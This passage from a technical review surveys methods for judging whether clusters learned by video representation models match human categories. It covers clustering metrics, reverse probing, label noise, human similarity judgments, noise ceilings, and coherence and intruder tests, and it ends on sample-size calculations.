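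*MVEB* (El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video representations, provides better evidence. It tested 14 models on the same tasks with and without sound. On average, adding sound raised scores by 0.016, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the annotators had used both sound and picture, and lowered them by 0.046 where the annotators had used only the picture. The standard deviations were about 0.06, larger than either average change, but both averages go in the direction that SeLaVi's results would suggest.

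The number of clusters also affects the scores. When Asano and colleagues roughly doubled it on VGG-Sound, from 309 to 619, purity rose from 38.0% to 42.7%, matched accuracy fell from 32.3% to 23.0%, and NMI hardly changed. The erratum doesn't cover this table, so the exact figures may be off, but the pattern is the same as in the swimming example.

### Results from 2026

Two large evaluations in 2026 ran a version of k-means on the representations of existing models. They set the number of clusters to the number of human labels, a hint that would be unavailable for a collection with no labels.

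*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) clustered clips from UCF101, which has labels for 101 human actions. The paper tested each model's usual output and every layer separately. The scores are V-measures, which range from 0 to 1 and are comparable to NMI.

| Model | Learned from text? | Usual output | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | No | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 | Yes | 0.35 | 0.77 |
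| PE-AV Small | Yes | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| PE-AV Large | Yes | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| X-CLIP | Yes | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| LCO-Embedding-Omni-3B | Yes | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | Yes | 0.95 | 0.93 |

V-JEPA 2 is the only one of the seven models that learned from video alone, and its clusters fit the labels worse than any other model's except Gemma 4's. Training on captions probably leads models to learn distinctions that people have words for. But the models also differ in size, design and training data, so the table can't show how much the text contributed. El Assadi and colleagues warn that UCF101 is common in the data used to train large video models, which could also raise scores.

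Layer 13 of Gemma 4's 42 layers scores about as well as V-JEPA 2, even though the model's usual output seems to hardly distinguish human actions. This is a reason to check more than one layer. The score for the best layer is slightly flattering, because Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used the human labels to find that layer.

The problem remains unsolved despite the score of 0.95. On the two clustering tasks in *MVEB*, the best model averaged 0.273, and LCO-Embedding-Omni-3B, which reached 0.94 on UCF101, averaged 0.270. Both of LCO-Embedding-Omni-3B's scores use the same measure, so the gap between them must come mainly from the clips and their labels. The wider pool of tasks behind the benchmark includes grouping clips by emotion and by speaker, and a representation that separates sports well may do poorly at both.

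*Unsupervised Video Class-Incremental Learning via Deep Embedded Clustering Management* (2026) shows a similar range among action collections. With representations from VideoMAE v2, which learned without labels, matched accuracy was 98.3% on UCF101, 62.8% on HMDB51 and 15.6% on Something-Something v2. New classes arrived in stages, which is probably easier than sorting all of them at once, so these figures aren't comparable with SeLaVi's. In Something-Something v2, clips that look alike often have different labels, which may be why its score is so low.

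### Predicting a cluster from many attributes

The scores described so far compare clusters with one set of labels. If a cluster contains videos of indoor swimming, the label "swimming" leaves out that they are indoors. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) developed a method that can use many kinds of labels together, but they tested it only on still images.

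An ordinary probe is a simple classifier that predicts a human label, such as "red", from a model's representation. Reverse probing instead predicts the representation's cluster from human labels. The researchers first used k-means to sort the representations of ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters. They then labelled each photograph with many attributes, including objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. ImageNet supplied 1,000 of the labels, and existing classifiers added the rest. Finally, the researchers trained a linear model to predict each photograph's cluster from all its labels, and tested it on photographs it hadn't seen.

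The score is based on the information that the attributes provide about the cluster:

I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | attributes)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains when we know all the attributes. In the swimming example, the four clusters have an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the activity removes 1 bit and knowing the place removes the other, so together they explain the clusters completely. With thousands of photographs and attributes, nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty exactly. The researchers instead used the linear model's average prediction loss, which is, in expectation, at least as large as the true value. A weak predictor therefore makes a representation look less interpretable than it is.

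The method can find combinations of attributes because it uses all the attributes together to predict each cluster. Suppose a representation has four well-separated clusters, with red squares at the top left, red circles at the bottom right, and blue squares and blue circles in the other two corners. No straight line separates red from blue, so an ordinary linear probe for "red" fails, and we might wrongly conclude that the model ignores colour. But predicting the cluster from the attributes is easy. The predictor for the red-square cluster can add one point for "red" and one for "square", and only red squares get both points.

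Real clusters had this structure too. Two clusters from MoCo-v2, a self-supervised image model, both fitted the ImageNet label "French horn", so the label alone didn't distinguish them. Adding "person" and related attributes made them much easier to distinguish, and one was better described as a person playing the French horn. Scene attributes similarly separated a cluster of volcanoes from one of mountains and creeks.

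The extra attributes helped MoCo-v1 more than the later MoCo-v3. Adding them all to the ImageNet labels raised NMI from 47.7 to 55.9 for MoCo-v1 and from 67.7 to 71.5 for MoCo-v3. MoCo-v3's clusters were already closer to the ImageNet labels, although it was trained without them. A supervised network with the same design scored 83.2 with all the attributes.

A high score doesn't mean that a person could describe the cluster, since the linear model may combine hundreds of attributes with different weights. A low score may only mean that the list lacked the right attribute. For example, SeLaVi's clusters of similar background music would score low on a reverse probe that had attributes for objects and scenes but none for sound. A reverse probe for video would need attributes for sound, direction, speed and the order of events, and existing classifiers may not be accurate enough to supply them.

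### Problems with the labels

All of these comparisons treat the human labels as correct. How justified this is depends partly on how people made the labels. For Kinetics, researchers began with a list of action names, looked for matching clips on YouTube and asked crowd workers whether each clip showed the action, so we don't know what the workers would have called the action themselves. For Something-Something v2, crowd workers received a label and filmed themselves acting it out. Those labels record what the person meant to do, which a viewer may not see in the clip.

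Many collections also give each clip only one label. If someone dives into a pool and then swims a length, one annotator may choose "diving" and another "swimming", and neither is wrong. The boundaries of an action are just as uncertain. A dive could start when the diver bends their knees or when their feet leave the board. If two annotators each sensibly mark four seconds of video but one starts a second later, they share three seconds out of a total of five, an overlap of only 60%.

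Label errors can lower the scores surprisingly far. Suppose a model separates swimming from diving perfectly, but five of the 50 clips in each group have the wrong label. Purity and matched accuracy fall to 90%, ARI to 0.64 and NMI to 0.53. The perfect clustering then has a lower NMI than the four clusters by activity and place had with correct labels.

El Assadi and colleagues found problems of this kind in some of the collections they used, particularly those for emotion. Some utterances express several sentiments but have only one label, some labels do not reflect sarcasm, and some clips appear clearly mislabelled. They flag the affected collections but keep the original labels so that new scores remain comparable with old ones.

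Labels can also be accurate and still leave out a reasonable concept. In *Language-Driven Graphs for Short Video Similarity*, Yugoshi and Marcacini had a language model describe 7,010 clips from MSR-VTT, each in one of 20 categories such as "music" or "travel". They then linked clips with similar descriptions. A music clip of a singer on stage was linked to live performances from the commercials and people categories. "Stage performance" is an obvious concept, but the 20 categories don't include it, so these links lower the purity score.

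Yugoshi and Marcacini conclude that the language model produces somewhat less pure groupings but deeper thematic connections. They support this with two neighbourhoods, which are too few to show how often a mismatch has such a sensible explanation. They also compare the purity of chains of linked clips with the wrong chance level, 5%, or one in 20 categories. A chain of two clips always scores at least 50%, because its most common category covers at least one of them.

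Researchers could find out how much of a low score is due to the labels by asking a second group of people to label a sample of the clips independently, then scoring the two sets of human labels against each other. If the two sets reach an NMI of only 0.70, a model that reaches 0.68 is close to the highest score these labels can support. But if they reach 0.95, the labels are not the main cause of the low score, and the next step is to watch the clips in the clusters that don't match the labels, since people can sometimes understand a low-purity cluster.

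## Comparing learned groupings with human judgments of similarity

Researchers can use human labels to test only the distinctions that someone decided to record. They can avoid this limit by asking people which clips seem alike, then checking whether the model also treats those clips as alike. Nobody has to name the groups, and a single comparison covers how the model organises all the clips.

### Odd-one-out choices and similarity matrices

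In an odd-one-out task, a person watches three clips and picks the one least like the other two. Each choice shows which pair the person found most alike.

Suppose we have four clips: a hug in a kitchen, a father comforting his son in a park, an argument in a kitchen and a fight in a park. Ten people judge each of the four possible sets of three. The table shows how many people left out each clip.

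| Clips shown | Hug | Comforting | Argument | Fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug, comforting, argument | 0 | 2 | 8 | – |
| Hug, comforting, fight | 1 | 1 | – | 8 |
| Hug, argument, fight | 7 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Comforting, argument, fight | – | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The similarity of two clips is how often people kept them together when both were on screen. The hug and the comforting appeared together 20 times, and people left out the third clip 16 times, so their similarity is 0.80. A similarity matrix is a table of these values for every pair of clips. For the model, researchers usually take the cosine similarity between the two representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose that our model pays attention mostly to the place:

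| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hug and comforting | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Argument and fight | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Hug and argument (both in a kitchen) | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Comforting and fight (both in a park) | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Hug and fight | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Comforting and argument | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two columns. Spearman's version ranks the pairs in each column from most to least similar and uses the difference d between a pair's two ranks:

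ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.49

Here n is the number of pairs. Some papers report the square, in this case 0.24, and call it explained variance or R².

We can also have the model make the odd-one-out choices, by leaving out whichever clip is not in its most similar pair. Given the hug, the comforting and the argument, it pairs the hug with the argument, which are both set in a kitchen, and leaves out the comforting. Only two of the ten people did the same. Over all four sets, the model matches 8 of the 40 human choices, or 20%, while guessing would match 33%. The correlation looks fairly good only because the model and the people agree that the last two pairs have little in common, so both scores are worth reporting.

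A single similarity matrix also gives each pair of clips a fixed score, regardless of which other clips are shown with them. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites evidence from the psychologist Amos Tversky that human similarity judgments depend on context. For example, clips of a hug and an argument might seem quite alike next to a clip of a volcano.

### The noise ceiling

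No model could match all 40 choices in the example, because people disagreed. A model that always gave the most common answer would match 31 of them, or 78%. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could be expected to reach given this disagreement. Researchers estimate it from how well some people's choices predict other people's.

To estimate the ceiling for odd-one-out choices, researchers can hold back one person's answer and predict it from the majority of the others. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports a ceiling of 67.8% for photographs of objects, from 30 people who judged the same 1,000 sets. For similarity matrices, researchers split the judgments into two random halves, build a matrix from each and correlate them. Half the data gives a noisier matrix than all of it, so they adjust the correlation r upwards to 2r ÷ (1 + r).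 If the halves correlate at 0.33, the corrected value is 0.50 and the ceiling for R² is its square, 0.25. A model with an R² of 0.17 then captures about two-thirds of the variance that any model could predict.

The ceiling also depends on how carefully people answer. For *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau (2025) collected 1.25 million odd-one-out choices about video clips from 6,036 online workers. They discarded 38% of the choices, mostly because workers showed signs of answering carelessly, and the remaining workers chose consistently 57% of the time. In a laboratory pilot with 48 of the clips, consistency was 70%. A model close to a low ceiling may therefore still miss distinctions that more attentive raters would make reliably.

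### What people use to group actions

People seem to rely heavily on social and emotional content when they judge similarity. Dima, Tomita and colleagues (2022), in *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, had participants drag three-second clips around a circle on screen, placing similar ones close together by any criteria they liked. The clips showed everyday activities such as eating, driving and looking after children. In one experiment, 300 people each arranged 30 clips from a set of 152. In the other, 53 people arranged all 65 clips in a separate set.

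The researchers then described every clip by its visual, action-related and social-affective features. The visual features included whether the scene was indoors, and the action features included the activity itself. The social-affective features were the number of people and how social, pleasant and intense the event was. In the first experiment, these four features on their own explained more than twice as much of the arrangements as either other group, and in the second, six times as much. Pleasantness and intensity seemed to contribute the most.

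Scenery still matters, though. In *A data-driven investigation of human action representations*, Dima, Hebart and Isik (2023) reanalysed the same arrangements without choosing features in advance. Nine or ten dimensions were enough to reconstruct them, including nature or the outdoors in both sets. Others were eating, cleaning, work and reading.

Even categories that come from human judgments can be easier to recognise than to name. New participants saw seven clips that were high on a dimension and one that was low, and picked the odd one out 80% of the time for the first set and 61% for the second. Guessing would give 12.5%. On average, only half of the participants agreed on a dimension's main label in the first set, and a third in the second.

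Bockes and colleagues found 28 dimensions in their much larger collection of 768 silent one-second clips, including craft, sport, food, child, crowd and water. An action can score high on several dimensions. Eating scores high on "mouth" and "food", and kissing on "mouth" and "interaction". To test whether people could use the dimensions, they asked 21 new participants to rate 20 clips on each one. Similarities between clips calculated from these ratings correlated at 0.78 with those calculated from the fitted dimensions.

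Instructions can change what people attend to. In *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision*, participants arranged action clips by purpose or by social content, depending on their instructions. To find out whether a model groups clips the way people do, researchers have to decide which human grouping to compare it with.

### Captions predict the judgments better than video models do

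Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning*, made the most direct comparison between people and video models. They collected 49,484 odd-one-out choices from 245 people about 250 three-second clips of social situations. They asked participants to "focus on what the people are doing", which probably drew attention away from the scenery. Because the clips form about 2.6 million possible sets of three, they used a selection that covered every pair of clips at least once.

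The researchers tested eight pretrained video models, including TimeSformer, a transformer trained to name actions, and three sizes of X3D, an older kind of network. They also gave 22 language models a one-sentence caption of each clip and compared their representations of the captions. The test used 50 clips and the 368 participant choices that involved only those clips. The best language model reached an R² of 0.134 and matched 70.4% of the choices, even though the participants had not seen any captions.

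The paper's text contrasts this with TimeSformer (0.102 and 63.6%), which it calls the best video model, but X3D-M did better in the paper's results table (0.124 and 68.5%). The language model therefore matched only seven more choices than X3D-M (259 versus 252), and none of the other language models had a higher R² than X3D-M.

Other studies give better evidence for the advantage of captions. In *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* (2025), the same researchers analysed 25,623 choices about the other 200 clips. Captions reached an R² of 0.170, against a ceiling of 0.252, while the best image model reached 0.134 and X3D-M reached 0.127. In *Words are all you need* (2022), Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues had people rate the similarity of all 4,950 pairs of 100 clips from Kinetics. Captions predicted these ratings better than six video models did. Combining captions with video representations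 predicted them best, so each contains information that the other lacks.

Garcia and Isik suggest that video models trained to name actions concentrate on movement and objects, whereas captions mention goals and feelings. A caption can distinguish friends boxing for fun from strangers fighting angrily. Captions also have an unfair advantage, because a person has watched the clip and chosen what to mention. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced human captions of photographs with automatic ones, the automatic captions performed poorly. Captioning models have improved greatly since 2022, so this may no longer be true.

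### Training a video model on human judgments

Garcia and Isik then trained TimeSformer on the human choices about the 200 training clips. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged, so only 1.9 million of the 123 million parameters were trainable.

The training combined two losses. One applies to single choices. If someone kept clips i and j together and left out k, the loss is:

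L = max{0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2}

Here d is the distance between two representations, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity. If i is 0.5 from j and 0.6 from k, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once k is at least 0.2 further from i than j is. The other loss is for the overall organisation of the representations. Six times in each pass through the data, the training took 24 clips and rewarded a high correlation between the model's distances and people's.

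| Model | R² | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer before fine-tuning | 0.102 | 63.6% |
| X3D-M | 0.124 | 68.5% |
| Best language model, using captions | 0.134 | 70.4% |
| TimeSformer, overall loss only | 0.121 | 63.9% |
| TimeSformer, single-choice loss only | 0.146 | 70.7% |
| The same, with extra comparisons | 0.157 | 66.6% |
| TimeSformer, both losses | 0.162 | 74.5% |

With both losses, R² rose by 58% and the model matched 40 more of the 368 choices than before, which puts it ahead of the captions. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, since each percentage has a margin of error of about five points. For example, adding extra comparisons to the single-choice loss raised R² but lowered the share of choices matched. The 368 choices cover the 1,225 pairs of test clips less than once on average, so the matrix of human judgments used to calculate R² is very coarse.

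Fine-tuning barely reduced the model's ability to recognize actions. A simple classifier on top of the frozen model scored 95.70% on UCF101, compared with 95.75% before. The representations also became better at predicting how pleasant people had rated an event and how dominant one person was over another, though the model never received these ratings. Predictions of whether people were communicating improved modestly, and predictions of intensity hardly improved.

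V-JEPA 2 was not among the eight models, but Garcia and Isik thought its style of training might narrow the gap. They later fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 on human judgments as well, and examined which parts of the picture it gave most weight to. Before fine-tuning, the model typically gave most weight to one person's torso or limbs. Afterwards it spread the weight over faces, hands and both people. These examples come from the five clips where the pattern changed most, so the usual change was smaller.

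All 250 clips come from one collection, and the participants were mostly students, with a mean age of 19.5. The training also pooled all participants' choices. If half the participants grouped clips by mood and half by activity, the model would learn a compromise that might not match anyone's judgments.

A good score after fitting is also weak evidence about what the model had learned before fitting. Avitan and Golan showed this with 20 image models, each adjusted to fit 4.5 million human choices about photographs. They used one adjusted model at a time to generate artificial choices, refitted all 20 to those choices and checked which predicted them best. Even with millions of choices, the model that had generated them was the best predictor less than 80% of the time. Their adjustment was simpler than LoRA, and nobody seems to have run this check on video models.

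### Similar geometry, different categories

A model can match people's similarity judgments perfectly without having any neurons that people can understand. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two representations, so rotating all the representations together leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, even if it turns neurons that each respond to one concept into neurons that each respond to several. Researchers have to examine individual features to find out whether a model with a human-like organisation also has features that people can understand.

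When clusters are compared with human judgments, one broad distinction can account for much of the score. Among the ratings that Garcia and Isik compared with the choices about the 200 clips, intimacy was the best single predictor. Its R² was 0.10, not far below X3D-M's 0.127, and further analysis suggested that the intimacy ratings largely reflected whether there were children in the clip. A model that separated clips with children from clips without them could therefore score fairly well even if nobody could understand the rest of its clusters.

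A model may also match people's similarity judgments only by using information that a caption would contain. After fine-tuning, TimeSformer's predictions overlapped more with those made from captions, but the model also explained more of the judgments that the captions did not. This suggests that it had learned something from the videos that the captions left out, although longer captions might have included it. A stricter test would use sets of three clips that have nearly the same caption, such as "a person pushes a cup", but differ in direction, speed or force. If the model still predicted which clip people chose as the odd one out, the captions could not be the reason.

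## Testing whether people can learn and describe a category

A similarity matrix shows how a model organises a whole collection, but not whether people understand any one category. The direct test is to show people some members of the category and see whether they recognise another. Nearly all results so far come from still images.

### Ten examples and two new images

Laina and colleagues began this line of work for machine-made groupings with a 2020 study of image clusters. In each question, they showed a participant ten random images from a cluster and two new images, only one of which belonged to the cluster, and asked which new image fitted better. This question has a correct answer, whereas earlier researchers had asked for opinions by having people name a grouping or judge whether it was meaningful.

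The coherence of a cluster X, also called learnability, is the probability of a correct choice:

C(X) = P[h(X̂, q₁, q₂) = z]

Here X̂ stands for the ten examples and q₁ and q₂ for the two new images in random order. The position of the image that belongs to the cluster is z, and h is the participant's answer. Describability has the same formula, with a written description D in place of the examples:

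C(X, D) = P[h(D, q₁, q₂) = z]

Guessing gives about 50% in both tests.

The team estimated each value from 20 questions with three answers each, and used the same pairs of new images in both tests. In the description test, nobody could answer more than one question a day about the same cluster, because the new images might have taught them what it contained.

Half of the clusters came from SeLa, the image method that Asano and colleagues later extended to video. The other half came from k-means on the representations of MoCo-v1. Each method sorted ImageNet photographs into 3,000 clusters, and the researchers tested ten clusters from each of seven bands of purity. They defined purity through entropy:

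purity = 1 − H ÷ log K

H is the entropy of the human labels within the cluster, and K is the number of labels, 1,000. This measure is much more lenient than the share of the most common label. A cluster split equally between two labels has a purity of 0.90, and one split equally among 32 labels still has a purity of 0.50.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices people made after seeing examples. The alternative image came from either a random cluster or the nearest cluster.

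| Purity | SeLa: random | SeLa: nearest | MoCo: random | MoCo: nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

People chose correctly 99.0% of the time for 20 ordinary ImageNet labels, such as "zebra" and "wooden spoon". They did almost as well on clusters of medium purity when the alternative was random. One of these clusters consisted of photographs of babies, for which ImageNet has no label. The most common label in the cluster was "bassinet", so comparing it with the labels would have underrated it. People found only SeLa's least pure clusters clearly hard to learn, and clusters like these often consisted of blurry or grainy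 pictures.

The 95% confidence interval for SeLa's 97.2% runs from 95.5% to 98.3%. This interval is too narrow to apply to all clusters of that purity, because it is based on 600 answers about only ten clusters.

### When the alternative comes from the nearest cluster

A random alternative is usually easy to reject. If the ten examples show dogs on grass and the new images show another dog and a teapot, a participant can choose correctly just by noticing the dogs. This doesn't show that the participant knows why the model grouped these particular dogs. Laina and colleagues found that both methods tended to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings, activity or pose rather than by breed.

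For a stricter test, the researchers took the alternative image from the other cluster whose average representation was closest. Accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. Agreement between participants also fell, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.07 and 0.52, so they weren't consistently making the same mistakes.

The main reason is probably that the clusters are too fine. There are three times as many clusters as ImageNet labels, so the nearest cluster often shows the same thing. If two neighboring clusters both show snow leopards, someone who understands "snow leopard" perfectly may still have to guess between them. Laina and colleagues therefore warn that this test alone is a poor indicator of coherence.

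The averages also don't show how much clusters differ. A band would score 65% whether people recognised every cluster slightly better than chance or recognised 30% of the clusters perfectly and guessed on the rest. Some neighbouring clusters are easy to tell apart. SeLa separated portraits of snow leopards from full-body views, and indoor volleyball from beach volleyball, a distinction that the ImageNet labels don't make.

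A low score can mean that the model has split one concept arbitrarily, or that it has split the concept by a difference people don't notice. Researchers could merge the two clusters and repeat the test against the next nearest cluster. If people then do well, they understand the merged category, although the reason for the split remains unknown.

### Descriptions written by people and by software

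The next table gives the percentage of correct choices when people saw only a description. All the alternatives here were random.

| Purity | SeLa: human | SeLa: automatic | MoCo: human | MoCo: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 90.7 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 96.5 | 92.7 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
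| 0.8–0.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 97.3 |

People usually did slightly worse with a human description than with examples. This was true even of the ImageNet labels, where people scored 95.6% with the name alone. The names included "admiral" and "monarch", which both refer to butterflies here, and someone who doesn't know that may look for a naval officer or a king. The clearest exception was SeLa's lowest band, where people did 12 points better with descriptions than with examples, perhaps because descriptions such as "low quality photo" worked so well there.

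A low score may also be the fault of the person who wrote the description. Researchers could check this by having several people describe the same category independently and testing each description.

To produce the automatic descriptions, Laina and colleagues ran an existing captioning model on every image. They then chose the caption s that best represented the cluster, which was the one with the lowest value of:

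(average distance from s to the cluster's other captions) − (average distance from s to other clusters' captions)

Suppose "dogs playing in the grass" has average distances of 0.3 and 0.8, which gives −0.5, and "an animal" has average distances of 0.35 and 0.6, which gives −0.25. The method picks the first caption, because the second is also fairly close to the captions of many other clusters.

On average, the automatic descriptions scored only about one percentage point lower than the human ones. But when the alternatives are random, a roughly correct description is enough. The 3,000 SeLa clusters received only 2,136 different captions, and 27 clusters shared "biological species perched on a branch", which doesn't help people tell them apart. The captioning model also did poorly with materials and shapes. It described a cluster that the researchers thought showed felt as "tennis ball", and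 one of black circles as "cup of coffee". Captioning models have improved a lot since this 2020 study, but descriptions from newer models also need to be tested against hard alternatives.

### Intruder tests and free naming

In an intruder test, people see several members of a category together with one outsider and have to find the outsider. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, used one to compare two image models that discover their own categories: their own model, LCBM, and an older one, BotCL. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half of them about each model. There were three kinds:

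- Find the intruder among five images.
- Look at four images from a category and choose another member from several options. The wrong options came from the same model's other categories.
- Name what a set of images has in common in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

People could also answer "none" in the first two tasks, but it counted as wrong. Accuracy was up to 25% higher with LCBM's categories than with BotCL's in the intruder task, and up to 64% higher in choosing another member. The names people gave LCBM's categories were also more alike, by up to 0.35 on a measure of similarity in meaning. These are the largest differences, so the typical advantage was smaller. The images were the ones that activated each category most strongly, which probably made the questions easier than typical members would have.

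People can pick out the intruder even when they misunderstand the category. In one sample question, the intruder was the only bird and the only black animal. A participant who thought the category was "light-coloured animals" would get the same mark as one who thought it was "mammals". Showing participants ten examples without an intruder makes such misunderstandings less likely, but the examples take longer to look at.

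Scores from different intruder tests aren't directly comparable. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used four passages of text, so a guess would be correct 25% of the time, compared with 20% in a test with five images.

Free naming, unlike the other two tasks, shows what people think the category is. The "no pattern" option lets people answer without inventing a theme. Researchers should count these answers separately, because a measure of similarity would treat identical "no pattern" answers as perfect agreement. People can also agree on a name that doesn't fit the category, so it's worth giving the most common name to new people as the description in a describability test.

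### Has anyone done this with video?

Nobody seems to have run a coherence, describability or intruder test on clusters from a video model. Kowal and colleagues call their video concepts interpretable based on example clips and overlap with known objects, and Tjitrahardja relied on a review of five clips per feature. Dima and colleagues ran an intruder test with clips, but on dimensions that came from human judgments.

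The closest study is *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, November 2026), which tracked how points move through a clip and clustered similar paths. It then trained a model to recognise actions from these clusters and from categories for objects and scenes. Participants watched the four clips in which a motion cluster was most active and rated how well the cluster matched the movement the clips shared. The motion clusters averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for categories based on body poses and 2.2 for those based on verbal descriptions of movement.

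In a separate comparison, at least 93% of responses favoured TraCE's explanations over those of two other methods, and about 78% favoured them over a third. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that people could recognise a new member of a cluster. A cluster's four best clips can look convincing even if the rest are a mixture. The clusters also came from tracked movement rather than a video model's representations, so the ratings are weak evidence about clusters in a model such as V-JEPA 2.

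### Adapting the test to clips

The clips should be long enough to show whatever the category depends on. For a cluster, the safest choice is the whole clip that the model encoded. Bockes and colleagues used one-second clips, which let people compare three side by side, but some actions take longer than that to make sense. They also screened their actions partly with still images, which may have excluded actions that people can recognise only from movement, so a test of video categories shouldn't screen this way.

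Longer clips make the test take longer. With ten examples and two new clips, all eight seconds long, one question takes 96 seconds of viewing, and 60 answers take 96 minutes. One-second clips would reduce this to 12 minutes. Using fewer examples would also save time, but the scores would be harder to compare with those for images.

Repeating the clips gives people a second chance to notice short events, but a loop without a pause can create a false event. When a clip of someone putting a spoon into a jar restarts, the spoon jumps from inside the jar to outside, which may look like someone taking it out. A short blank screen between repetitions avoids this. In *Comparison of Human Experts and AI in Predicting Autism from Facial Behavior*, raters watched each video just once. That makes sense for measuring first impressions, but people learning an unfamiliar category should probably be able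 to watch again.

Raters should have the same information as the model. The autism study removed the sound because its AI system used only faces. Videos used to test V-JEPA 2's categories should also be silent, because the model receives no sound and raters could otherwise succeed by listening. For a method like SeLaVi, which formed clusters around background music and wind, raters need the sound. Repeating the test without sound would show how much they rely on it.

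Random alternatives are even less informative for video than for photographs, because the setting often reveals the answer. *Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations via Dense Trajectory Clustering* (2020) found that one method, without extra information about movement, clustered videos mainly by scenery, such as swimming pools and grass. If the alternative to a swimming clip shows a kitchen, people can choose correctly without looking at the swimmer. A better alternative is a clip of someone diving into a similar pool. It's worth reporting separate scores for random alternatives, the nearest cluster, and clips with the same setting but a different action.

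A member of the category played backwards makes a poor alternative, even though the setting stays exactly the same, because raters could reject it for looking unnatural without understanding the category. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), five people detected reversed motion, shuffled frames and similar changes with 97% accuracy. For "pushing a cup from left to right", a real clip of someone pushing a cup from right to left is better.

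Clips from the same original video often share a room, a person and a camera angle, so the examples and the two new clips should all come from different videos. People can also learn the category from the new clips, even if nobody tells them which answers were correct. Each person should therefore see a category either with examples or with a description, and preferably answer only one question about it. Whoever writes the description shouldn't see the clips used in the questions.

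Two controls would make the scores easier to interpret. Familiar labels such as "swimming" would show how well attentive people can do with this set-up, as the ImageNet labels did for images. Groups of randomly chosen clips would show the real chance level, which may be above 50%.

### How many answers are needed

Suppose three raters each answer the same 20 questions about a video cluster, and 43 of the 60 answers (71.7%) are correct. If the raters were all guessing, a result this good would occur about once in 1,900 tests.

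The exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, consists of all the true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with 43 correct answers. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which 43 or more correct answers would occur 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, 43 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time:

Σ (k = 43 to 60) C(60, k) × pₗᵏ × (1 − pₗ)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Σ (k = 0 to 43) C(60, k) × pᵤᵏ × (1 − pᵤ)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

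C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are correct. Solving the equations gives pₗ = 58.6% and pᵤ = 82.5%. The raters are doing better than chance, but the cluster could be anywhere from fairly hard to fairly easy to recognise.

This calculation assumes that the 60 answers are independent, which they aren't quite. All three raters see the same pair of clips, so if one pair is confusing, all three are likely to get it wrong. If the raters always agreed, there would be only 20 independent observations. With 14 of the 20 correct, the interval would run from 45.7% to 88.1%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Each rater also answers 20 questions, so one careless person affects a third of the data.

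One remedy is to resample the data in whole groups. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) did this with 32 participants, keeping or leaving out all of a person's answers together. In our example, we could draw 20 questions at random with replacement, keep all three answers to each, calculate the accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose all three raters got the same 13 questions right, only one rater was right on four others, and nobody was right on the last three. Then 43 of the 60 answers are correct, and the standard error is about 9 percentage points, rather than the 6 we would get by treating the answers as independent. With only three raters, this still can't show how much the result would change with different people.

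It is better to recruit many raters and use more pairs of clips. Sixty pairs with one answer each require as many answers as 20 pairs with three, and give more independent information. But raters' agreement can't be measured with only one answer per pair, so a sensible compromise is to collect three answers for some of the pairs.

The number of independent answers needed for a margin of error w is approximately:

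n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ w²

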